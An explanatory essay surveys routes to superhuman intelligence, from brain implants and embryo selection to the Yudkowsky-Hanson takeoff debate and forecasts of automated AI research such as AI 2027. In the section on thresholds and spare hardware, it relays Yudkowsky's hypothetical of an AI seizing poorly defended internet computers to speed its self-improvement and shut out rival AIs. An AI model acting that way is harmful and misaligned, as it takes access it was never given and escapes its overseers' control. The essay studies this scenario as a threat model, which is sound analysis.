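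The second number is the important one for Vinge's purposes. A tool that lifts people towards the machine's level is useful, but it produces nothing the machine could not have produced alone. An earlier analysis by the same three researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found the same pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that teams in that analysis beat the better partner by 0.46 when the human was stronger, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was. In an example from *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), an AI was right 73 per cent of the time alone, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone, and the two together were right 69 per cent of the time. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that people accept wrong advice that sounds authoritative and reject right advice that they don't understand.

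If that pattern holds, then as AI improves, mixed teams will do better than people alone but worse than AI alone. The evidence calls for caution because only 171 of the 1,955 measurements in the 2026 analysis include a test of the AI alone, and the results vary enormously between experiments. Teams also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which is closer to how people use AI at work than answering a single question together. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory because they can't tell whether dividing the work caused the improvement.

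### Brain interfaces

Electrodes in the brain would connect a person to a computer more closely than a screen and keyboard do. In 1993, Vinge wrote that a link of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. He thought it feasible because the brain can learn to use electrodes that are not in exactly the right place. Plugging into the optic nerve, he wrote, might give about 1 million bits per second but would need a huge number of electrodes, placed very precisely.

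Patients have not reached Vinge's lower figure. One user of a Neuralink implant exceeded 10 bits per second within his first week of moving a cursor by thought, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The same source gives 8 to 10 bits per second for an able-bodied person using a mouse. Vinge's lower figure is ten times the rate of 10 bits per second, and his upper figure is 100,000 times that rate.

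Implants that decode speech have made the most impressive progress. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) reports that Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS, communicated more than 1.9 million words over nearly two years, at an average of 56 words a minute. He used the system at home without researchers present, and *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he works full time. The 99 per cent accuracy in that title comes from structured tests. In everyday use, 92 per cent of his sentences came out mostly correct or better, according to Zhang Mengran's 2026 report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

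The decoder chooses from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. If all were equally likely, each would carry about 17 bits, and 56 words a minute would come to about 16 bits per second. The true figure is lower because real sentences are predictable. Another system averages 78 words a minute but chooses from only 1,024 words, or 10 bits each, so the same method gives an upper estimate of 13 bits per second. In November 2026 a team in Shanghai announced that a woman with ALS was producing Mandarin at 80 to 110 characters a minute, with a second implant to read the tones, according to Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026).

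The company Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits per second for its implant on its *Clinical Study* page, 10 to 20 times what it says Neuralink and the BrainGate research group have shown in trials. But that benchmark came from sheep listening to tones, not from patients trying to communicate.

All these systems restore an ability that illness took away, and none lets anyone communicate faster than a healthy person can talk. They also mostly carry information out of the brain, whereas amplifying intelligence would presumably require sending a lot in. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that sending more in would gain little, because the eyes already deliver nearly 10 million bits per second and the difficulty is in making sense of them. Vinge, who saw a version of this problem himself, suspected that the brain would have to grow up around its new connections and suggested experiments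 on animal embryos.

Clinical testing is the slowest step, because surgeons have to implant each new design in volunteers and doctors then have to follow those people for years. By January 2026 Neuralink had 21 users. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) describes the leading companies as moving from early feasibility studies to the pivotal trials that regulators need for approval. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) found the safety evidence fragmented, with small groups of patients and incomplete long-term follow-up. Regulators are this careful even with paralysed patients, who have much to gain, so they are unlikely to be quicker to approve brain surgery for healthy people who want to be more intelligent.

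### Selecting embryos

Biological enhancement could mean drugs, gene editing or embryo selection. Embryo selection is the closest to practical use. A couple has several embryos made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each, and a statistical score predicts which embryo would grow into the most intelligent person.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). Choosing the best of two embryos would add about 4.2 points on average, the best of ten 11.5, the best of 100 18.8 and the best of 1,000 24.3. They assume that the predictable differences among one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a gain of about 11.5 points. The best of 1,000 is only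 3.24 above it, so choosing from a hundred times as many embryos roughly doubles the gain.

Real predictions are much worse than that. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that selecting embryos with the scores then available would gain about 2.5 IQ points. In 2024 The Guardian reported that the American start-up Heliospect was nevertheless charging couples up to 50,000 dollars to test 100 embryos and promising a gain of more than six points. In 2025 the firms Nucleus Genomics and Herasight began to offer intelligence predictions openly. Most IVF patients have only a handful of usable embryos, so they cannot get the gains estimated for choosing among 100 or 1,000.

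Even a gain of 24 points would only move a child of average parents to a level that about one person in twenty already reaches. Going beyond the human range would take repeated selection. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos in each of ten generations could add up to 130 points, but at 25 years a generation that would take 250 years. It could be much faster if biologists learned to make human eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, because they could then go through many generations in a laboratory before anyone was born. They have made eggs and sperm this way in mice, but nobody has a safe way to do it in people.

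The last generation would still have to grow up. A child conceived in 2026 will not begin a research career until about 2050, twenty years after Vinge's window closes.

### Whole brain emulation

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known case that emulated brains could arrive before other human-level AI. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he argued that engineers can steadily improve the scans, cell models and computers that emulation requires, without anyone having to understand how the brain thinks. For AI, he relied on an informal survey in which he asked experienced researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human ability in the past twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries, while Hanson expected emulations within about one.

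Hanson imagined that companies would copy a few hundred of the most productive people many times over and run most of the copies far faster than human speed. In his scenario, the economy might double every month or so, and the era might last only a year or two by the calendar. Emulation could therefore be a brief stage on the way to some other kind of mind.

Brain mapping has advanced since 1993. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with roughly 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly, and fills over a million cubic millimetres.

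Getting from a map to a working model may be the harder step. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but decades of effort have not produced an emulation that behaves like the worm in every respect. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but it leaves out much of how strongly they affect one another and how this changes as the animal learns. Still, a simple model based on the fly map correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and set off feeding, so a map can be more informative than its critics expected. In late 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated about nine million neurons of a mouse's cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, but they used general data on cell types and connections rather than copying a particular mouse.

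Hanson was right that emulation needs no theory of thought, but machine learning turned out not to need one either. His estimate for AI failed. The survey measured the slow progress of many separate subfields up to the early 2010s, and most of them soon moved to large neural networks and sped up. People who map brains now also depend on neural networks, to trace each cell through thousands of microscope images.

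### Networks and Digital Gaia

In 1993, Vinge thought the Internet was progressing fastest of all his IA projects. He compared it to the biologist Lynn Margulis's picture of the biosphere as a data processor, but a million times faster and with millions of humans as its intelligent agents. This route requires connections, stored knowledge and some way to combine many people's contributions into one line of thought. Vinge suggested inventing "Rules of Order" for people working together this way, so that they could contribute their expertise without their egos.

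Most of humanity is now online. Well under 1 per cent was in 1993, and about six billion people were by 2025, so the human half of the network has little room left to grow. Vinge wrote in 2010 that the human side stops at a few billion people however good the network is, while the machine side has much more room to grow. The slow step is people reading, arguing and agreeing, which they still do at about the speed they always did.

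Success on this route is hard to define. Vinge wrote in 2005 that humanity as a whole is "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". If so, the network route reached its goal before anyone built a computer, and no singularity followed. A stricter test is whether people and their networks can do things that no ordinary institution could. Wikipedia and open-source software are good candidates, but they are closer to very large libraries and workshops than to a single mind. Perhaps the Internet's largest contribution to the singularity so far is the mass of text on which developers trained their AI systems, which Vinge did not list.

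Vinge also thought in 2010 that Digital Gaia, the scenario in which processors embedded in everyday objects amount to a superhuman being, was a "clearcut, credible path". There are now billions of such processors in cars, meters, phones and doorbells. Most follow fixed programs or send their readings elsewhere, and they show no sign of being a mind. AI has concentrated in data centres instead, because large models need thousands of fast chips that constantly exchange data, which processors in everyday objects can't do. Small models that run on cheap devices could still change this, but Digital Gaia would then be a way of distributing AI rather than an alternative to it.

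### How long each route takes to improve

In a 2008 special report, Zorpette and colleagues described the expectation that machine generations would follow one another in weeks or days rather than decades or years. The rival routes are far from that pace. The lengths in this table are approximate.

| Route | What has to happen before the next improvement | Length |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI tools | Developers release a better model and people learn to use it | Months |
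| Brain interfaces | Engineers design an implant, surgeons fit it and doctors follow the patients | Years, but less for the decoding software |
| Embryo selection | A child grows up | 20 to 30 years |
| Whole brain emulation | Scientists scan and model a whole brain; after that, programmers edit it | Unknown for the first, then possibly as short as for AI |
| Networks | People adopt new tools and habits | Years, without distinct generations |

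The parts that improve quickly in the table are all software, and much of that software is AI. Harrell's implant, for example, stayed in place for two years while its decoder improved. The rival routes therefore now depend on AI as well as on better hardware. A breakthrough in AI now speeds up brain interfaces and brain mapping, but faster brain mapping has done little for AI. Embryo selection gains least from AI, because better predictions do not shorten the time a child takes to grow up.

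A short improvement cycle has little value if it doesn't improve the mind. With AI tools, only the tool improves, so over several cycles the machine contributes a growing share of what the person and the tool can do together.

### Whether directing AI agents is a separate route

Many people now work by directing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves and come back with results or questions. Vinge quoted an idea from the writer David Brin that describes this fairly well. The computer would be a "neo-neocortex" that supplies as much processing power as anyone wants, while the organic part would want things and set goals, which people have always been good at.

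Whether that counts as IA or AI depends on what the person contributes. If the agents would soon go wrong without someone to choose the problems and notice bad answers, the work is a form of IA, and any superhuman intelligence belongs to the person and the agents together. If the results would be about the same without the person, it is AI. Most present work lies in between, and people at leading AI laboratories still steer much of what their agents write. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was a merger by this test, since Alpöge guided the search and Claude supplied a crucial idea. Kurzweil expects people and machines to merge much more literally.

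If mergers count as IA, Vinge's 1993 forecast looks better than the record of brain implants suggests. A person with agents may well pass the best unaided humans at some kind of work before any AI can do that work alone. This possibility weakens the claim that AI will arrive first, but it doesn't support the idea that IA is a way around AI, because this kind of IA can't exist until somebody has built most of the AI. Vinge half expected this in 1993, when he wrote that advances in AI would often have applications in IA, and vice versa.

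The claim that AI will *improve* fastest is stronger. In chess, the person went from choosing moves to choosing between programs, and then a program took over that job too. People might keep the job of setting goals for longer, because a chess program doesn't need to be told what its owner wants, but an agent that runs part of a business does. But a person who only sets goals is no longer doing the thinking that Vinge wanted to amplify. The person and machine together might be superhuman by then, but nearly all of the superhuman ability would be in the machine.

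## The case for a change within days or weeks

A mind that developers can copy, edit and speed up may not stay at human level for long. In his 2008 essay for Zorpette and colleagues, Vinge suggested that the best answer to the question of whether computers will ever be as smart as humans is probably "Yes, but only briefly".

Vinge's estimates of how long the transition would take got shorter over the years. In 1993 he expected the runaway to outpace every earlier technical revolution, and put the post-human era "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event that set it off. He thought this event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, and imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been catatonic and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. In his 2005 talk he shortened the time to perhaps less than 100 hours, and added that there would be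 no obvious precursors, or only the kind that come before an avalanche or an earthquake. The takeoff might start as a side effect of an innocent experiment, or as the climax of an arms race. By 2008 he was writing of a transition that took one successful experiment and a matter of hours. He found it very hard to be optimistic about a hard takeoff and wanted people to try for a soft one.

Vinge gave few reasons for expecting such speed, and the 1993 paper offers only analogies. In the 2008 passage that Gizmodo quotes, he argues that it is possible partly because malicious software can spread so fast, citing the Slammer worm. His other reason is his usual comparison with the rise of humans, who could cause change orders of magnitude faster than other animals.

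### The worm and the rise of humans

The Slammer computer worm began spreading on 25 January 2003. David Moore and colleagues reported in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers, too quickly for anyone to organise a response.

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes of finished code that did not improve as it spread to at least 75,000 computers. Its growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies were clogging the network. A large AI model would also have trouble spreading this way. A model with a trillion numerical settings, at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which is more than two billion times the size of Slammer, and an ordinary computer can't run it. Slammer is good evidence that an already superhuman AI could act in many places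 before people noticed, but it has no bearing on how long an AI would take to become superhuman.

The comparison with early humans is more relevant because it involves a new kind of mind. If superhuman machines were 1,000 times faster than us, they would get through a century of human progress in about five weeks. To do it in 100 hours, they would have to be nearly 9,000 times faster. So the analogy gives roughly Vinge's timescale if the next step up is as large as the last one and progress consists entirely of thinking.

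However, these figures describe how fast events move once the new minds exist. The takeoff that produced human minds was slow, since our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold.

### Feedback

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for a hard takeoff at much greater length. In late 2008 he debated it with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and some later pieces.

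Yudkowsky and Hanson used the word "foom" for the kind of takeoff Yudkowsky expected. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition of it as a "fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours. The resulting system would be far smarter than anything else, and could quickly make technological advances that would take humans decades. Hanson objected to "local" at least as much as to "fast". In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, he described the typical scenario, in which a small team finds a big improvement to the architecture of its AI system. Both the team and the system start out tiny by the world's standards, but the system becomes more powerful than everyone else put together.

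In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest each year gains a constant amount, so total returns after time t are y = mt, where m is the rate. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest gains in proportion to the total, dy/dt = my, which gives compound growth, y = e^(mt). People have improved technology with brains that stayed about the same, whereas an AI that rewrote its own methods would be reinvesting its gains. Yudkowsky argued that this process should either stall, because improvements fail to produce further improvements, or accelerate too fast for people to follow. He compared a moderate pace to a keyhole, because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

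A commenter on the post pointed out that the equation has no keyhole, because m can take any value. Capability doubles every 0.69/m, so it doubles yearly if m is 0.69 per year and daily if m is 0.69 per day, with the same feedback in both cases. Another commenter, Phil, asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff while declining to make numerical predictions. Yudkowsky replied that you can estimate the size of the keyhole an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing the asteroid's exact path. Most conceivable speeds are much slower or much faster than the pace of human affairs, so it would be a coincidence if AI matched it. That would be convincing if we knew nothing about the starting speed, but as Phil answered, people will do all the early work on the AI and will keep making its parts for a time, so it starts at the human pace.

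Feedback also cannot make a takeoff shorter than its first doubling. Even if each doubling took half as long as the one before, a runaway within 100 hours would need a first doubling of 50 hours or less, and something other than feedback would have to produce that initial speed.

Hanson answered the feedback argument with a historical example. He imagined a company called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries, and asked what would persuade an investor to believe in it. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. He proposed a set of mutually improving computer tools in 1962, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools had apparently not made its members radically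 productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop wasn't recursive enough, because better tools left the team's brains unchanged. A self-improving AI would not have that limitation. It would still have to find the small insights, though a cleverer designer would find them faster.

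### Thresholds and spare hardware

One of Yudkowsky's suggestions for what might make the first doublings so quick was a threshold of insight. An AI that can only adjust its own code is limited, but at some point it would understand AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook, and he expected the real runaway to happen then. Phil thought this would give plenty of warning, since an AI that good would probably have developed over years.

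Yudkowsky also noted that humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA and have brains with similar gross anatomy, yet their abilities are very different. He thought a few final changes might have turned a passable design into an extraordinary one, and that AI designers could stumble on something similar. He called this only a light suggestion, because the two lineages separated long enough ago for many complex changes to build up, and the decisive change might have been in motivation, such as greater curiosity.

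Another weakness of the comparison is that evolution selected for surviving offspring rather than intelligence. A simple change that would have made apes much better at inventing things could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. AI developers are looking for such changes, so they are less likely to leave them unused. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later took over Hanson's side of the debate, made this central to the case for gradual change, although *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. The threshold may also have been language, which let people build on what others had learned, in which case AI systems trained on human writing have already passed it.

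According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson would be influenced by examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and in particular by evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report by Yudkowsky reprinted in the debate book, analyzes an intelligence explosion in terms of returns on investment. A mind can use its thinking to make minds bigger, faster or better designed, and the outcome depends on how much additional thinking this yields. He argued that the fossil record shows no sign of steeply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, since brains did not improve more and more slowly under natural selection. If he is right, that removes one objection to an intelligence explosion but doesn't tell us how long one would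 take.

Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI could speed up its improvement by spreading to spare hardware. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or legitimately rents a large number. Human brains grew fivefold in five million years, but an AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until each fission causes, on average, more than one further fission.

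His own numbers imply a slower change. For a system partway between brute-force search and human understanding, he guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make improvement only 10 times faster. The fifty-year plan would then take five years. He expected the improvements to compound after that, but finishing the plan in two weeks would require a further 130-fold speedup. The uranium comparison doesn't establish the speed either. Above the threshold, a pile may double its output in minutes or in a tiny fraction of a second, depending largely on how soon one fission leads to the next. For AI, the equivalent is the time it takes to produce an improved system, which may have a minimum.

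### Trade and leaks

If one project did make an important discovery, its lead would depend on conditions that Hanson listed for competition in any field. The best competitor gets further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices, but its lead shrinks when rivals can see and copy what it does, or when firms buy parts from each other, because some of the winner's gains then go to its suppliers. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while the gains from farming and industry were much more widely shared. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, partly through shared standards.

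Yudkowsky agreed that these conditions matter but thought several of them would be different for AI. Many firms can use the same good design, but an AI that seized most of the poorly defended computers could keep other AIs out of them. He also expected AI projects with different values to share less than Engelbart did with his fellow scientists.

So far AI development looks more like what Hanson described. The leading companies depend on the same few chip makers, hire one another's staff and usually match one another's models within months. But they keep some of their strongest systems to themselves, and a company that used such a system only for its own research would reveal less to its competitors.

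### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson did expect a sudden change, but in the world economy as a whole. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted a model to estimates of total world output over the past two million years. In the version he preferred, output grew at a steady exponential rate for a very long time, then switched to a much faster rate with farming and again with industry. He added the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison, although that is not a measure of output.

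| What was growing | Doubling time | Speed-up over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Output of hunters | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Output of farmers | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Output of industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

If the next speed-up is the same size as one of these three, the world economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hunting and farming each lasted about eight or nine doublings. If the new mode lasted as many, it would end within months, and a still faster one could follow.

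In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson wrote that machine intelligence at or above the human level could bring about the change. Econlib (2008) quotes the article's estimates of a 60- to 250-fold speed-up and a doubling time of a week to a month. These don't quite agree with his present doubling time of about 15 years, which would shrink to between three weeks and three months. A range of a week to a month fits the 6.3-year doubling time in his older paper.

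Even if we accept the numbers, they do not match Vinge's takeoff. In a later passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson estimates that the transition itself would take roughly a decade. In his model, a new growth mode can also exist on a small scale well before it affects total growth, so anyone who knew where to look would find precursors.

The numbers are also far less precise than they seem. Hanson tried a second model with one more mode, which fitted almost as well (an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7) but allowed a next doubling time of anything from about three weeks to four years. He had only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. His preferred model also had the mode with a 6.3-year doubling time becoming dominant in about 2020, but world output still grows by only about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years.

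Others see no separate modes in this history. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes a growth rate that rises with the size of the economy, by roughly 40 to 70 per cent each time the economy doubles. Growth accelerates in this account too, but without sudden steps from which to predict another. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, who had modelled the same history, thought the data were so bad that sophisticated mathematics might not improve on an informal argument. Hanson himself wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within the next century, in the abstract of another version of his paper.

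### What large training runs do to the picture

A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* guessed in 2008 that an AI's program would be small and already well optimised, and that its mind would consist mostly of a vast number of learned coefficients. This describes today's systems well, and it makes self-improvement slower than Yudkowsky pictured. An AI can write a better learning program in minutes, but it usually has to train a new model to benefit.

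Training a large model is slow, expensive and partly predictable, which is very different from a group adjusting some parameters and finding that its machine has woken up. Meta used up to 16,000 chips to train its largest Llama 3 model and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than 100 million dollars to train. A model's abilities build up over weeks, and developers can test it during that time. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted how well GPT-4 would fit its data from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, although some specific abilities remained hard to predict.

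Some gains have been very fast, however. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random moves and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of chips. Yudkowsky had already cited AlphaGo Zero, a related system for Go, as evidence for his side, because one simple design had outdone a great deal of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that a good tool for board games is little evidence of how many tools a general intelligence needs. Language models have since weakened that reply, because much the same training made them good at translation, programming and mathematics. But they took enormous computing power and many small improvements from many laboratories, which is closer to what Hanson expected. Yudkowsky had suspected that a midsize computer cluster would be enough for high-grade thinking.

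The part of Vinge's story that holds up best is that a small adjustment can have a large effect. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues told a model to think step by step before it answered, and its score on a set of school arithmetic problems rose from 18 to 79 per cent. They did not retrain the model, which already had the ability but had not been prompted in a way that elicited it. A discovery like this takes effect at once on every computer that runs the model. The same kind of discovery would matter much more in a model that was already close to the best human researchers.

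A hard takeoff could also come from a different kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) recalls that a decade or two ago, people often discussed scenarios in which a small team's system went from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time. He still expects something like this, from future systems that learn more like the brain does and need much less compute than today's. If he is right, the record of large training runs is a poor guide to how fast a takeoff would be. But nobody has built such a system, so its rate of improvement can't yet be measured.

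Yudkowsky's case no longer depends on a takeoff within days. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares say AI might cross a sudden threshold like the one between apes and humans, but they think superhuman AI would be just as dangerous if it arrived more slowly.

The last part of a longer process might also take only days or weeks. If AI's capability doubled in a year and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, the eighth doubling would take less than three days. By then people would have had nearly two years of warning.

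## The case for years of progress in months through automated AI research

Most people who now expect a fast takeoff think it will take longer than a few days. They expect AI companies to hand over more and more of their research to AI, until the companies make several years of progress in one year. The companies already have the chips, improving models and a commercial reason to try, but they don't yet have an AI that can do all of an AI researcher's job.

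### How the loop would work

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe AI taking over AI research in three stages. AI first writes the code, then runs experiments towards a goal someone else has set, and finally chooses which experiments are worth running. They say Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code and is very good at running experiments, but is still well behind people at choosing goals.

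The evidence on experiments includes a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Staff give the model code that trains a small AI and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so real training runs will not speed up 52-fold.

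Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant doing no better than the weak model alone, and 100 per cent meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

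A company whose AI could do all three jobs would immediately have an enormous research staff, because the chips that train a model can also run it. Suppose training takes 10^26 operations over 100 days, and the finished model needs 2 × 10^11 operations to produce each word or piece of a word. The same chips could then run more than half a million copies, each producing 100 words or pieces of words a second. The real number would be lower, since chips spend much of their time moving data and the copies would need some of the chips for experiments. Even a tenth as many copies would far outnumber the researchers at any AI company.

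The copies would then look for better algorithms. If they halved the compute that a model needs, the same chips could run twice as many copies, or the same number of copies of a better model. Those copies would then look for the next improvement.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined whether this could continue on a roughly fixed stock of chips. The answer depends mainly on the return to research, r. If r is above 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency comes sooner than the last. They considered this a serious possibility. They argued that the compute needed for experiments and the time needed to train new models would slow a software intelligence explosion but not necessarily prevent it.

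Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated its size in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model has three main unknowns:

- how much faster software improves once AI has taken over all the research, for which they allowed anything from 2 to 32 times;
- how quickly further improvements become harder to find;
- how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

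After running the model with many combinations of values, they guessed there was about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

Both probabilities assume that AI has already taken over the research, so they don't indicate when an explosion might begin. The years of progress are also larger than they sound, because they count recent gains from both more chips and better software, and software alone would have to match them. If software has lately contributed about half of progress, fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as usual, and fitting in ten requires twenty times. The model's inputs are guesses over wide ranges, so someone who thinks that good ideas are running out quickly could use the same model and get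 a much smaller explosion.

### Software, chip design and chip production

Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguished three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in which AI can improve the software it runs on, chip design, or chip production.

The software loop is the fastest because it requires no manufacturing. A better way of prompting a model takes effect the same day. Training an existing model further may take days or weeks, and training a large new one from scratch usually takes months.

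In the chip-design loop, AI designs better chips, which then run more AI. Even if AI produced a design instantly, an advanced factory would need about three months to turn a blank silicon wafer into finished chips, and engineers would then have to test and install them. Each cycle would therefore take at least several months, compared with a year or more today. The new chips would also make up only a small part of the total stock at first.

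The chip-production loop is the slowest. AI and robots would build more chip factories, the machines inside them, and the power stations that supply them. A new factory now takes roughly two to four years to build and equip, so the first cycles would take years unless robots built much faster than people do.

The two slower loops have more room to grow. Better software can improve a given chip's performance only up to a limit, but factories can keep making more chips until energy or materials run short. A software intelligence explosion could end before anyone finished building a new factory. If it never started, the slower loops could still speed up progress, but over years rather than months.

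### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known account of the software loop is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month. The AI Futures Project, run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
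| Early 2026 | Help with much of the coding | 1.5 times normal |
| January 2027 | Do research engineering almost as well as top experts | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Code better than any person | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Do AI research better than any person | 50 times |
| End of 2027 | Surpass people at every intellectual task | Faster still |

In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its AI, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. This raises the speed of progress only from three times normal to four, because coding no longer limits the research. The big jump comes in September, when AI is also better than people at deciding what to try, and OpenBrain then makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

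The authors have since moved their dates both earlier and later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the passage from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected it to take somewhat longer because they thought growth in compute and research staff would slow.

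By April their dates were getting earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone arrives when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. An important reason for the change was that the length of coding tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take people, was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half.

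In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has a serious weakness. Nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's engineers, or whether any length would be enough. Lifland et al. now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up those engineers and extrapolate from that, which made their dates only slightly earlier.

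The largest revision came in November, after the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts the speed-up due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They define this roughly as an AI researcher good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human team and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

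The forecasts have therefore returned to roughly where they started, which counts in the scenario's favor. But forecasts that move by more than a year on a few months of evidence are not very precise, and the latest change depends heavily on one estimate for one company. METR itself would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

### Clark's and Patel's forecasts

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, gave more than a 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. The forecast doesn't specify how fast the AI would work. If it trained its successor without help but took as long as people do, the forecast would be correct, but there would be no intelligence explosion.

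In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, which they consider unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the work while people still choose the direction and judge the results, and efficiency gains continue to compound. In the third, AI designs its own successors. They think we are probably heading into the second and consider the third plausible but not inevitable.

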